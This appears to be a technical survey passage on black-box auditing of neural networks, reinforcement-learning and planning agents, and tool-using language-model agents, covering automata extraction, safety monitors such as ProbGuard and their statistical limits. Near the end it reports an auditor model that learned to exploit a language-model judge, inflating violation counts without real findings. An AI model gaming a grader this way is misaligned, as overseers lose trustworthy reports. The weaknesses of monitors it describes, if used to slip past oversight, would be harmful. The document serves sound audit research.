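After the model-guided tester found its first counterexample to the textbook automaton, it needed only 173 more tests to find the next six. The first counterexample had added states to the hypothesis, and the tester could start from those states instead of reaching them by luck. An auditor who finds one unexpected answer therefore has good reason to keep testing from that point.

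A rule about balanced brackets shows how much the choice of tests matters. The strings consist of letters and round brackets, and every bracket must have a partner. PAC sampling with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01 found two counterexamples, the second after 2,163 tests, and accepted the resulting model. The randomised W-method found six more counterexamples to that model, after an average of 166 tests each. PAC sampling missed them because random strings over 28 symbols seldom contain several properly nested brackets. Muškardin also wrote a tester that favours inputs that move the model from one state to another, which here are the brackets. It needed about seven tests per counterexample.

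The check that looks inside the network did badly on brackets in Muškardin's experiment, where it also stopped after two counterexamples. It did better on a different pair of bracket networks that Weiss and colleagues trained, producing models in 400 seconds that handled brackets nested eight deep, while random sampling produced models that handled only two or three levels. How well a check works evidently depends on the network, so success on one network is weak evidence that the check's result on another is correct.

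### What a counterexample says about the network

Many counterexamples only reveal errors in the hypothesis automaton. For example, the hypothesis may handle brackets nested only two deep, while the network correctly accepts a string nested three deep. Counterexamples where the network misclassifies the string matter most to an auditor.

For example, the email network classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly, yet Weiss and colleagues found within seconds that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. Weiss and colleagues describe such cases as "annoyingly frequent" among networks with perfect test scores. Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, gives the same reason for extracting automata, that a perfect score on a test set of any size does not establish which strings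 a network accepts.

A misclassified string such as "25.net" is also easier to use than a model with thousands of states, because nobody can tell what the network has learned by reading a 15,084-state automaton.

### The TAYSIR competition

In these experiments, the people who trained the networks also extracted the automata. In TAYSIR, a 2023 competition, different people did each job. *TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organisers gave each team trained networks and the validation data, but did not say what most of the networks had learned. The teams had to submit simpler models, and the organisers compared the models' outputs with the networks' outputs on a hidden test set. More than 40 teams registered and seven submitted a model.

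The winners, Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, describe their method in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (2023). They used the same model-guided tests as before. The tests needed no changes for transformers because they don't depend on the network's internals. The table gives results for six of the networks that output accept or reject.

| Network | Training data | States in the winners' model | Disagreement with the network on the hidden test set |
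|---|---|---|---|
| 2, recurrent | finite-state rule, 16 symbols | 8 | 0% |
| 7, transformer | finite-state rule, 64 symbols | 2 | 0% |
| 6, recurrent | finite-state rule, 64 symbols | 18 | 0.002% |
| 1, recurrent | finite-state rule, 4 symbols | 7,708 | 7.5% |
| 11, recurrent | proteins, enzyme or not | at most 501 | 0.8% |
| 8, recurrent | proteins, enzyme or not | no usable model | 33% |

Muškardin and colleagues report error rates of 0.0002 per cent for network 6 and 0.075 per cent for network 1. The organisers' results, however, list these rates as the fractions 0.00002 and 0.07503, or 0.002 and 7.503 per cent, which correspond to the percentages in the table.

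The 18-state model of network 6 disagreed with the network on only two strings in 100,000, but a stronger check found many counterexamples, and the model grew substantially. The eight-state model of network 2 made no errors on the hidden test set, but stronger tests produced a model with ten states, so the eight-state model was not equivalent to the network.

A larger automaton can be a worse model of the network, as happened with Network 1. The 7,708-state automaton matched the network on all 10,000 validation strings but was wrong on 7.5 per cent of the hidden strings. Its perfect validation score was no evidence of accuracy, because the team had also used the validation strings as tests during learning and L* had already corrected the automaton on them.

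The organisers trained network 1 on a finite-state rule, though Muškardin and colleagues suspected that it followed a rule too complex for any finite automaton. The network followed the original rule on 99.8 per cent of test strings. If the hidden test set contained the same strings, the automaton for that rule would have disagreed with the network on only about 0.2 per cent of them. The extracted automaton was thus far larger than one would expect given how rarely the network broke the rule, and it still described the network's usual behaviour less well than the original rule did.

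For network 8, learning continued without settling on a structure, and stopping it at different points did not improve accuracy. Two other teams and the organisers' baseline all had the same error rate, as they would if each had given the same answer for every protein. The data alone do not explain the difficulty, because network 11 was trained on the same proteins and the winners' model of it was wrong less than one per cent of the time.

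All of these networks are tiny. The two-state model was extracted from a transformer with a single block and about 900 weights, not counting the table that translates symbols into numbers. The largest transformer in the competition, from a second track in which networks predict probabilities, has eight blocks and roughly four million weights in total. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had 175 billion, more than 40,000 times as many.

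For the second track, the winners grouped the probabilities into a limited number of intervals and had L* treat each interval as an output. Their model of the large transformer had 1,412 states, and its mean squared error was only 28 per cent lower than the baseline's, whereas their error on several recurrent networks in the same track was thousands of times lower. These results give no evidence that a complete automaton for a current language model would be small enough to learn or accurate enough to use.

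### Checking one rule

An auditor can check a particular rule without extracting the whole automaton. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) applies black-box checking to recurrent networks. The auditor writes the rule as an automaton that accepts every string the network is allowed to accept. The model checker searches each L* hypothesis for a string that the hypothesis accepts but the rule does not, and the auditor tests any such string on the network.

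If the hypothesis obeys the rule, the method draws random strings and looks for ones that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. If it finds none, it reports that the network satisfies the rule. This means that, with the chosen confidence, the share of random strings that the network wrongly accepts is below ε. The method does not always terminate, because it may keep finding counterexamples.

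Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained 30 networks on randomly generated automata and checked 138 rules, with a limit of ten minutes per check. They compared their method with plain random testing and with learning a full model first.

| | Random testing | Full model first | Property-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules found broken | 122 | 30 | 109 |
| Average time | 92 seconds | 444 seconds | 21 seconds |
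| Average queries | 286,063 | 3,701,916 | 28,318 |
| Average length of the violating string | 111 symbols | 7 symbols | 11 symbols |

As with the protocols and controllers, most of the effort of learning a full model was wasted. The final hypotheses averaged 319 states when the goal was a complete model and 26 with the property-directed method. But random testing found the most violations. In at least 13 cases, the property-directed method either missed a violation and reported that the network satisfied the rule, or ran out of time. An auditor who can make enough queries should therefore use both random testing and the property-directed method.

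The short strings from the property-directed search can also point to a whole family of errors. In one case the network wrongly accepted the string *a, b, c, e, e*, and the first four symbols formed a loop in the learned automaton. The researchers repeated the loop between one and 100 times, and the network accepted every resulting string. They found repeatable errors of this kind behind 81 of the 109 violations. Even a rough model was useful here because it suggested which further strings to try.

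The researchers also trained seven networks to recognise possible chains of infection in records of who had met whom. The networks were about 99 per cent accurate on test data. Hypotheses with two states were enough to find an invalid chain that each network accepted, such as one linking two people who had never met. The networks may have failed because these chains were only two people long, while the valid chains in the training data had between five and 15.

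*On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020) presents a related method that learns an automaton only for the violations, the strings that the network accepts but the rule forbids. If this automaton accepts no strings, the auditor gets a PAC guarantee that the network follows the rule, without having to model the rest of its behaviour.

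### Nested structures and tree automata

A finite automaton cannot track brackets nested to any depth, just as it cannot keep an unlimited count of open payment requests. Some researchers therefore extract grammars, which can describe unlimited nesting with a few rules. An earlier method for doing this, by Benoît Barbot and colleagues, searched a recurrent network's hidden values for counterexamples. They also assumed that the network rejects every string with unmatched brackets, so their method recorded "reject" for these strings without running the network on them.

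In November 2026, da Silva and Yovine removed both restrictions. They represent strings as trees, in which each opening bracket has one branch for its contents and another for the closing bracket and whatever follows. A *tree automaton* reads such a tree from the leaves upwards and accepts or rejects it. They draw random trees instead of inspecting hidden values, which gives them a PAC guarantee that also applies to transformers. Their learner also uses the network's answers on strings with unmatched brackets.

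The test case was a transformer that another researcher had trained to recognise balanced brackets. The learner that assumed strings with unmatched brackets would be rejected needed 136 queries and returned the correct textbook grammar, which has two rules. The other learner queried the transformer on 12,001 such strings, and the transformer accepted 9,535 of them, including some with too many opening brackets and some with too many closing ones. The resulting tree automaton has 53 states instead of two.

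The 9,535 errors do not give an error rate because the strings were not a random sample. As a control, da Silva and Yovine ran the same procedure on 15 targets that follow their grammars exactly, and none accepted any of the 24,228 strings with unmatched brackets.

With ε = δ = 0.05, the new learner's guarantee allows the tree automaton to disagree with the transformer on up to five per cent of randomly drawn trees. The first learner can pass the same statistical check at any ε and still miss every case where the transformer wrongly accepts unmatched brackets, because its check compares the grammar with a version of the transformer that is assumed to reject them. A mapper that records a refusal for every malformed message sent to an agent would likewise hide how the agent actually responds to those messages.

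## What can be guaranteed about reinforcement-learning and planning agents?

Automata extracted from recurrent networks describe the networks themselves. For reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards for their actions, researchers usually model the environment instead. This is because an automaton of a policy without memory would have only one state, and the complexity lies in the situations that follow from each action.

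The environment model is usually an MDP whose inputs are the agent's actions. Once the auditor knows which action the policy picks in each state, they can calculate the probability of an outcome such as a crash. They can also use the model to work out how to steer the agent into a particular situation and test it there.

### Learning a model from continuous measurements

In the benchmark Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags. Eight numbers describe its state, and the same combination hardly ever occurs twice. A learner that treated each combination as a separate output would produce a model with hundreds of thousands of states. Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, present a method called CASTLE that forms far fewer states:

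1. It records 2,500 runs of a trained agent.
2. If there are many measurements, it reduces them to a few features that still predict which action the agent took.
3. It sorts similar observations into clusters, and the learner sees only the cluster's number. The start, success and failure get labels of their own.
4. IOAlergia, the passive algorithm that merges histories with similar futures, builds an MDP from the relabelled runs. One cluster can become several states if different things tend to happen next.

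CASTLE then calculates which strategy is most likely to succeed in the model, tries it in the real environment, and learns a new model from the enlarged data. After 15 to 25 rounds of 50 runs each, the models for four benchmarks had between 213 and 1,122 states.

These models are supported by evidence that strategies calculated from them often work. In Lunar Lander, such strategies landed the spacecraft 81 per cent of the time with hand-picked features and 35 per cent with automatically chosen ones. No theorem bounds the models' errors. The convergence theorem for learning MDPs from samples requires that the state, input and output together determine the next state, and clustering can violate this. For example, one cluster may contain both a position from which the spacecraft can still brake and one from which it cannot. More data will not separate the two if the recorded history does not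 distinguish them.

### Comparing two agents in the same situations

A crash may have been unavoidable from the agent's position, so it does not prove that the agent made a mistake. *Differential testing* therefore compares how often two agents fail in the same situation. Martin Tappler and Bernhard Aichernig proposed it for safety testing with learned automata in 2023, and the 2024 version of *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* applies it to continuous environments.

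To choose the situations, the tester that Muškardin describes needs access to one agent's *Q-values*, which are its estimates of the total future reward after each possible action. A large gap between the highest and lowest Q-values in a state means that the choice of action matters there. The tester adds up these gaps over the states that the agent visits in each cluster during 1,000 runs, and selects the ten clusters with the highest totals.

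For each selected cluster, CASTLE refines the environment model until the model yields a strategy that reliably reaches the cluster. One of the two agents then takes over and either completes the task or fails. The agents take turns for up to 8,000 runs. After each run, the tester compares their failure rates using Fisher's exact test and stops if the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level.

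Muškardin compared agents trained with two common algorithms, DQN and PPO. In Lunar Lander, their average rewards were almost identical, at 280 and 283, but PPO failed significantly more often in eight of the ten clusters and DQN in none. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, both agents had perfect average scores, but DQN failed more often in six clusters and PPO in none.

Checking after every run raises the chance of a false alarm above the nominal 5 per cent. With a standard test, five evenly spaced checks raise it to about 14 per cent, and this procedure can involve thousands. The Lunar Lander result is still unlikely to be due to chance. Even if each cluster had a 40 per cent chance of a false alarm, eight or more false alarms would occur only about 1 per cent of the time, and the differences would not usually all point the same way.

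The result ranks two agents in situations that the steering strategy can reach. It gives no upper bound on how often the better agent fails, and it will show no difference between two agents with the same dangerous behavior.

### Searching for hard situations

An earlier method finds difficult situations without learning a model. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano and colleagues, 2022) used it to test agents that play Super Mario Bros. A search program tries actions until it completes the level, backtracking from dead ends. This reveals *boundary states*, from which the player can still survive but one wrong action can make losing certain. The tester replays the recorded actions up to a point at or near a boundary state, then lets the agent take over.

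If actions have random results, the search has to repeat them. To see an outcome of probability *p* at least once with confidence *c*, it needs log(1 − c)/log(1 − p) repetitions, which is 22 for p = 0.1 and c = 0.9. This confidence applies to only one outcome of one action. If the search depends on seeing 100 such outcomes, 22 repetitions of each action will almost certainly miss at least one. For 90 per cent confidence in seeing all 100, 66 repetitions of each are enough. To choose the number of repetitions, the tester also has to know the smallest probability that matters.

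The safety tests stay close to one successful route through the level. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), which proposes a different method, cautions that these tests may miss some safety problems in more complex environments.

*Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, August 2026) introduced Delta, which also looks for decisions that are safe but worse than necessary. Delta first spends two hours searching for failures and records everything the agent does. It then trains a second agent, the challenger, on these records alone. It starts both agents from the same positions and reports an issue whenever the challenger earns more reward.

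Delta assumes that the agent and the environment are both deterministic, so one run of each agent is enough to prove that a better course of action exists from a given starting position. In five simulated environments, Delta found an average of 2,518 issues per two-hour run, 50.2 per cent more than the best competing search in each environment. All the searches used the same challenger, so the advantage comes from how Delta chooses starting positions.

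Many of these issues are similar. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, Delta found 3,752 issues, but the agent's behaviour in them followed only three or four patterns. Any difference in reward, however small, counted as an issue.

He and colleagues also trained the original agents further on the challenger's better runs. For a simulated one-legged robot, this reduced failures on the known dangerous starting positions from 154 to 40. But a new two-hour search of the improved agent found 106 failures. An auditor who retests a repaired agent only on its old failures will therefore overestimate the improvement.

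For environments with randomness, He and colleagues run each agent five times from every starting position and apply a statistical test. With wind added to the one-legged robot's environment, Delta reported about 88 issues per run. Some of these could be false alarms, because even if both agents were equally good from 1,000 starting positions, the test would report an issue for about 48 of them.

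If the challenger never wins, He and colleagues regard this as evidence that the agent is close to optimal. But the challenger learned only from the agent's own records, so it may never have seen a better strategy that the agent also missed.

### Proving safety from a sample of decisions

*Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest claim about a trained policy. Its method, importance-driven testing, can prove for every state of an environment whether the policy is safe there, without checking the policy's decision in every state. The auditor must supply a complete model of the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP).

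For each state, the method calculates the highest and lowest probability of staying safe that any policy could achieve from there. Every policy is safe from a state if the lowest probability is above the required threshold, and none is if the highest is below it. In the remaining states, safety depends on the policy's decisions. The method ranks these states by how much the choice of action affects the highest achievable probability, and queries the policy in the top-ranked ones. It then deletes the actions the policy did not choose and recalculates both probabilities.

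Suppose a robot must avoid lava with probability at least 0.95. At a junction, turning left leads to firm ground, where even the worst sequence of actions avoids lava with probability 0.99. Turning right leads to a slippery path, where even the best sequence avoids it with probability only 0.60. If the policy turns left, the auditor can conclude that it meets the requirement from the junction without checking what it does on the firm ground. If it turns right, it fails the requirement whatever it does next.

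The process always ends, because the auditor eventually either settles every state or knows all the policy's decisions. In a grid world with lava and 196 states, 33 decisions were enough to prove that one policy was safe from 145 states and unsafe from the other 51. When the method picked states at random, it had to check almost all of them. Pranger and colleagues also checked drone controllers in an environment with 25,517 states. At the two highest wind levels, the controllers were unsafe from 15 and 775 states, respectively, where safe behaviour was possible.

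The proof has four requirements:

- The model contains every state and the correct probability of every transition.
- The policy has no memory and always picks the same action in the same state.
- Each model state includes everything that the policy reacts to.
- The auditor can ask for the policy's decision in any chosen state.

An error in the model can invalidate the result. Suppose a route crosses ten slippery tiles, and the chance of sliding into the lava is 0.1 per cent per tile in the model. The calculated probability of crossing safely is 0.99. If the true chance is 1 per cent per tile, the true probability is 0.904, below the threshold of 0.95.

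The grid-world experiment was less sensitive to such errors because it required safety with probability one. To check that requirement, the auditor needs to know only which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. Data can support the claim that a transition is impossible, but cannot prove it. If a transition never occurs in 30,000 independent attempts, its probability is below about 0.01 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

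Pranger and colleagues plan to use learned models. A proof would require a limit on the model's error. If the model's next-state distribution is within a total variation distance of η of the true one in every state, the probability it gives for an outcome within *H* steps is off by at most *H*η. To keep that error to at most 0.01 over 200 steps, η must be at most 0.00005. Estimating a single transition probability that precisely, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 740 million observations by the Hoeffding bound. CASTLE provides no such limit.

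The method also needs many tests in large environments. For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues clustered similar important states and tested one-fifth of each cluster. If all the tested states passed, they marked the whole cluster safe. This needed up to five times fewer tests, but it no longer proved that every state in a cluster was safe. If a cluster of 25 states contains one unsafe state, testing five of them misses it 80 per cent of the time.

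For software environments, the program can replace a written model. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) analysed the safety of agents for Atari games exactly, using only the emulator that runs the games. All the agents violated several critical safety properties. By contrast, the solvers reviewed in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) analyse the trained network, which a black-box auditor cannot do.

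### Learning what a planning agent can do

A planning agent works out a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. A *symbolic model* can describe the agent's abilities by listing the preconditions and effects of each action. For example, a warehouse robot can pick up a parcel only if its gripper is empty and it is at the shelf. Afterwards, it is holding the parcel.

*Asking the Right Questions*, by Pulkit Verma, Shashank Rao Marpally and Siddharth Srivastava, presents a way to learn such models. Each query gives the agent a starting state and a plan. The agent reports how many steps it can carry out and which state it ends in. The learner picks queries for which two candidate models predict different answers, and discards the candidate that is wrong.

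Before an action can be taken, a fact such as "the gripper is empty" may have to be true, have to be false or not matter. The action may then make the fact true, make it false or leave it unchanged. That gives nine combinations for each pair of action and fact. With five actions and ten facts, there are 9⁵⁰ possible models, about 5 × 10⁴⁷. The learner settles one small part of the model at a time, so it doesn't have to go through them all.

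Verma and colleagues prove that the algorithm stops and that every model it returns is functionally equivalent to the agent's true model. The proof works because there are finitely many candidate models, truthful answers never eliminate the correct one, and the learner continues until no query can distinguish between those that remain. The theorem requires deterministic actions, fully visible states, truthful answers and a list of facts sufficient to describe the agent.

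Like a fault domain in conformance testing, the list of facts limits in advance which models of the agent are considered. If the only fact in the payment assistant's model is whether a request is open, no candidate can represent a count of cancelled requests. The true model is then not among the candidates, and the theorem does not apply. The learned model also describes only what an agent *can* do. It may show that the warehouse robot can enter a restricted area, but not whether it will.

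*Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) addresses agents that change after they are first assessed. The method starts with the old model and a few recorded runs of the changed agent. It looks for parts of the model that no longer fit and focuses its queries on them, so the number of queries needed depends on how much the agent has changed.

The theorem guarantees that the updated model is consistent with all the recorded runs and query answers. This is weaker than equivalence, which also requires the recorded runs to show what has changed. For example, if an update lets the robot open a door without a badge but no recorded run shows any sign of this, the updated model can still list the badge as a precondition.

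Related work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) looks for higher-level abilities and describes them in terms users know. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (2023) extends the approach to actions with random effects and gives conditions under which the learned model converges to the correct one.

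### What each method needs and what it can certify

| Method | What the auditor needs | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Differential testing with a learned model | Recorded runs, a simulator and one agent's Q-values | One agent fails more often than another in particular situations |
| Search for boundary states | An environment that can be restarted, and the smallest relevant transition probability | Failures and failure rates near one successful route |
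| Delta | The reward function, and a deterministic agent and environment | The agent could have earned more from particular starting positions |
| Importance-driven testing | A complete and correct MDP, a deterministic policy without memory, and its decision in any chosen state | Proof that the policy is safe or unsafe from each state |
| Importance-driven testing with clusters | The same model, and the ability to run the agent from chosen states | A safety map that may miss unsafe states |
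| Query-based assessment | A sufficient list of facts, deterministic actions and truthful answers | An exact model of what the agent can do |
| Query-based update after a change | The old model, and recorded runs that reveal every change | An updated model that is consistent with the evidence, and correct if the runs reveal every change |

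## What has been learned about tool-using language-model agents?

Researchers have mostly modelled tool-using language-model agents from their logs, without choosing queries. The clearest example is ATLAS, which Lopez-Miguel and colleagues applied to an agent that tests computer security by trying to gain full control of a machine. ATLAS uses Alergia, the passive algorithm that merges histories with similar futures.

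### From logs to a Markov chain

The agent, which ran on the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash, faced 12 deliberately vulnerable virtual machines. It made 20 attempts on each, with at most 20 turns per attempt. In each turn it sent a command and received the machine's output as text. The same language model then served as the mapper:

1. It read the logs and proposed categories for the agent's actions and for what the agent observed, such as a useful discovery or an error.
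2. It merged categories with the same meaning.
3. It went through each run again and gave every turn one action category and one observation category.

Alergia used the 20 labelled runs on each machine to build a *Markov chain*, a state machine that has no inputs and moves between states with fixed probabilities. The chain describes the agent and the machine together, so it can't predict what the agent would do if the machine responded differently.

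The chains showed patterns in the agent's behaviour that are hard to see in a single log. On one machine, the agent often sent malformed commands after a particular kind of discovery. After finding the decisive clue, it used it immediately in only 30 per cent of cases and otherwise kept exploring. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues condensed two other chains, of 41 and 57 states, to seven states each to explain how the agent succeeded, but they caution that condensing can hide important steps.

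They also tested whether the chains could help two smaller language models. Without advice, the models succeeded in 3 and 1 of 60 attempts. When a program followed the chain during each attempt and suggested one command at a time, they succeeded in 17 and 23. The chains therefore helped to pass on useful knowledge. But the suggestions drew on commands stored from the original runs, and no comparison gave the models those commands without a chain, so the improvement doesn't show that the chains' states and probabilities are correct.

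### What 20 runs can support

In the chain for one machine, every path ends in success, so the calculated probability of success is 100 per cent. Even if all 20 attempts succeeded, they would show only that the failure rate is at most about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. An agent that fails 14 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent would take 299 successes in a row.

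The probabilities in a chain are also uncertain. If the agent used the clue immediately in six of 20 cases, the estimated probability is 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12 to 54 per cent.

Small samples also make it hard to find the right states. Twenty runs contain at most 400 turns, or about seven per state for the 57-state chain. Alergia uses a Hoeffding test to decide whether to merge two histories. With α = 0.05 and seven observations of each, it keeps them separate only if their frequencies differ by more than 1.03, which is impossible. With 20 observations of each, the threshold is 0.61, so Alergia would still merge two situations with the same label if the agent's next step succeeded 20 per cent of the time in one and 75 per cent in the other.

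### Why ATLAS has no completeness guarantee

More runs would improve the estimates but would not make ATLAS complete in the sense of the W-method, because ATLAS, like any passive method, cannot test situations that are missing from the logs.

ATLAS also has no equivalence query, so it never searches for behaviour that contradicts the finished chain. An auditor could record new runs and test whether the chain can produce them. If 299 independent new runs all fit, the auditor could say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of runs under the same conditions fall outside the chain. This PAC guarantee would cover which runs are possible, but not the chain's probabilities.

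Both the chain and this check depend on the mapper's labels. A language model used as the mapper may label the same turn differently a second time, or put a harmful action in a harmless category. If it mislabelled one turn in 50 at random, about a third of 20-turn runs would contain at least one wrong label. A hand-written mapper can also be wrong, but the auditor can read its rules.

### Does the next step depend only on the current state?

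In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the next step depend only on the current state. With enough data, ATLAS can give one label several states if different things tend to follow it. Other systems treat each label as a single state.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these, a monitor that predicts danger while an agent is running. An expert chooses conditions that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of true and false conditions is a state, so three conditions give at most eight states. The monitor counts the moves between states in recorded runs and calculates the probability of staying safe from each state. If that probability falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

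The table shows results for a simulated household agent running on GPT-4o mini, with 30 recorded runs per task.

| Response when the calculated safety falls below the threshold | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warning, threshold 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop, threshold 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, threshold 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

The warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by about two-thirds but also modestly reduced the number of tasks completed. This is evidence that the monitor is useful, but doesn't establish that the calculated probabilities are accurate. In a separate test on simulated driving, where the controller was not a language model, the monitor raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3. At 0.7, it flagged every safe scenario and gave its earliest warning, 38.66 seconds before a collision.

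The PAC theorem in *ProbGuard* requires between 530 and 100,000 runs for the household tasks to estimate the probability of staying safe to within 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. A weaker version requires between 185 and 1,016 runs for driving. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs and acknowledge that this is too few for a certificate. If an auditor only counted safe outcomes in 30 runs, the margin of error would be about 25 percentage points.

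The theorem also assumes that the states contain everything that affects the next step. Suppose the faulty payment assistant serves customers who approve or cancel each request with equal probability, and the model's state records only whether the last request was cancelled. Over many sessions, one in seven requests that follow a cancellation leads to an unapproved payment, so the model predicts a risk of 1/7 after every cancellation. The actual risk is zero after one or two cancellations in a row and 100 per cent after three. More data would make the estimate of 1/7 more precise but would not correct this error. Because the model puts the chance that the next request is safe at 6/7, or about 86 per cent, after every cancellation, a monitor that steps in when that chance is below 80 per cent will never do so, and one with a threshold of 90 per cent will do so after every cancellation.

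TraceToChain, a method from *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026), includes a test for this problem. The method groups similar steps from an agent's logs into clusters and treats each cluster as a state, with additional states for success and failure. The test checks whether the last two states predict the next one substantially better than the current state alone. With enough data, this would expose the faulty payment model, because the risk is zero after a single cancellation and one in three after two or more. The test could still miss a dependence on something a customer said ten steps earlier.

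TraceToChain also fits the chain to half of the logs and compares the chain's predictions with the other half. In seven simulated agent systems, the predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was off by at most 5.3 percentage points. These results show that the method can recover a suitable chain, but Tran-Truong and Le left testing on logs from real agent benchmarks for later work, so they have not yet shown that such a chain describes real agents.

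Two related systems, AgentGuard and TriCEGAR, build models for checking agents while they run. Roham Koohestani presented AgentGuard in 2025. According to Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, people have to define its states. TriCEGAR, by Koohestani and four co-authors, uses decision trees to derive conditions from the logs and builds a Markov decision process. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of agent validation, describes monitors such as AgentGuard as local safeguards that cannot replace evidence gathered before deployment.

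### What a model checker's answer means

A model checker can use any of these models to calculate the probability of reaching an unsafe state. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, calls this probabilistic model checking. If the checker calculates an 86 per cent chance of staying safe, that figure is exact for the model but only an estimate for the agent, because it depends on the choice of states, the number of runs and the conditions under which the runs were recorded.

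Some of the calculated risk may come from a statistical adjustment rather than observed behaviour. TraceToChain adds one to every count so that moves missing from the logs do not get a probability of zero. Suppose the model has five clusters and the agent visits a state 20 times without failing on the next step. The estimated probability of failing on that step is then 1/27, or 3.7 per cent, entirely because of the adjustment. ProbGuard makes a similar adjustment for the household tasks, but gives zero probability to moves that the expert has ruled out. If the expert wrongly rules out a move, the checker can report no risk where there is one.

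A chain with loops can also be used to analyze runs of any length. A checker could calculate what happens within 100 turns in an ATLAS model, although no recorded run lasted more than 20. That result relies on the agent behaving in later turns as it did in earlier ones.

### Certificates that need no automaton

An auditor who only wants to know how often an agent's answers are acceptable does not need a model of the agent's behaviour. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, proposes a reliability certificate that uses only the agent's answers. The auditor asks each question ten times, groups equivalent answers and ranks them by frequency. For a sample of *calibration questions*, the auditor also finds the correct answer's rank.

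Suppose there are 99 calibration questions and the target is 90 per cent. The auditor sorts the 99 ranks from best to worst and takes the 90th. If that rank is 2, the auditor returns the two most frequent answers to each new question. If a new question is *exchangeable* with the calibration questions, meaning that every order of the 100 questions is equally likely, its correct answer has at least a 90 per cent chance of a rank no worse than the 90th, and so of being among the returned answers. This holds for any number of calibration questions and any agent, however unreliable.

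Exchangeability fails if the provider updates the agent after calibration, if customers ask different kinds of questions, or if an attacker chooses questions after seeing the calibration set. The guarantee is also an average over all questions. If 90 per cent of questions are easy, and the returned answers include the correct one for 99 per cent of the easy questions but only 9 per cent of the rest, the overall rate is still 90 per cent.

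In tests with GPT-4.1, the rate fell short of the 90 per cent target on three of five benchmarks, at 70.7, 79.2 and 83.8 per cent. Mouzouni attributes this to questions that the model never answered correctly. When there are too many of these, the theorem requires a set containing every possible answer, but the sets in the experiments contained only answers that the model had given. Two later comparisons in the same paper list about 98 per cent, rather than 83.8, for the same benchmark, model and target.

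Mouzouni also derives a single *reliability level* by dividing the number of calibration questions for which the most frequent answer is correct by one more than the total number of calibration questions. The paper treats this level as a guaranteed minimum, but the theorem applies to a target chosen before the auditor sees the results. If the most frequent answer is correct 90 per cent of the time and the auditor checks 50 questions, the reliability level will exceed that rate in 43 per cent of audits.

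The certificate is also harder to apply to a tool-using agent, which usually acts once instead of voting. It describes the majority answer, which can hide rare behaviour that a customer may see in a single run. All the experiments used single questions, and Mouzouni leaves longer interactions with agents for future work.

### Auditors trained to find broken rules

Another approach is to train a language model to look for violations. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a simulated flight-booking service with eight tools and 20 rules, such as asking for confirmation before booking. The target was a language model with 30 billion weights. The model trained to audit it had four billion weights, played a customer, and had access only to the conversation. During training, a set of checks examined both the conversation and the tool calls, and rewarded the auditor for finding violations.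 The first violation of a rule in a conversation received full credit, the second violation of the same rule received half, and later ones received none.

The table shows how many rules each method caught the target breaking at least once in 50 conversations.

| Method | Rules found broken, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Fixed scripts | 1 |
| Untrained auditor, 30 billion weights | 7 |
| The same auditor with worked examples | 9 |
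| Trained auditor, 4 billion weights | 11 |
| Fixed scripts written by an expert who knew what triggers each rule | 11 |
| Cooperative simulated customer, 30 billion weights | 12 |

Training helped a small model find more broken rules than a much larger untrained auditor. But the cooperative customer, which was only trying to complete its bookings, found one more broken rule than the trained auditor. An audit should therefore include ordinary successful sessions as well as attempts to cause trouble. Counting violations alone would also be misleading, because a version rewarded for varied violations of any kind recorded the most violations but found only seven broken rules.

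These figures come from checks with fixed criteria. Originally, a language model judged four of the rules, and by that measure the best trained auditors found 12 broken rules. On 208 cases, two human annotators agreed with each other almost perfectly, but the language model matched their shared judgement only 39.6 per cent of the time. One auditor learned to exploit the language model's mistakes. During its training, the number of supposed violations of the confirmation rule rose from 133 to 302, but the fixed check confirmed none of them. ATLAS uses a language model for a different labelling task, so this error rate does not apply to it, but the result shows why an auditor should check such labels against human judgements.

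The checks also need access to tool calls. In one conversation, the target correctly asked the customer for a missing departure airport, but it had also run a flight search without one. A mapper that recorded only the reply would have missed the violation.

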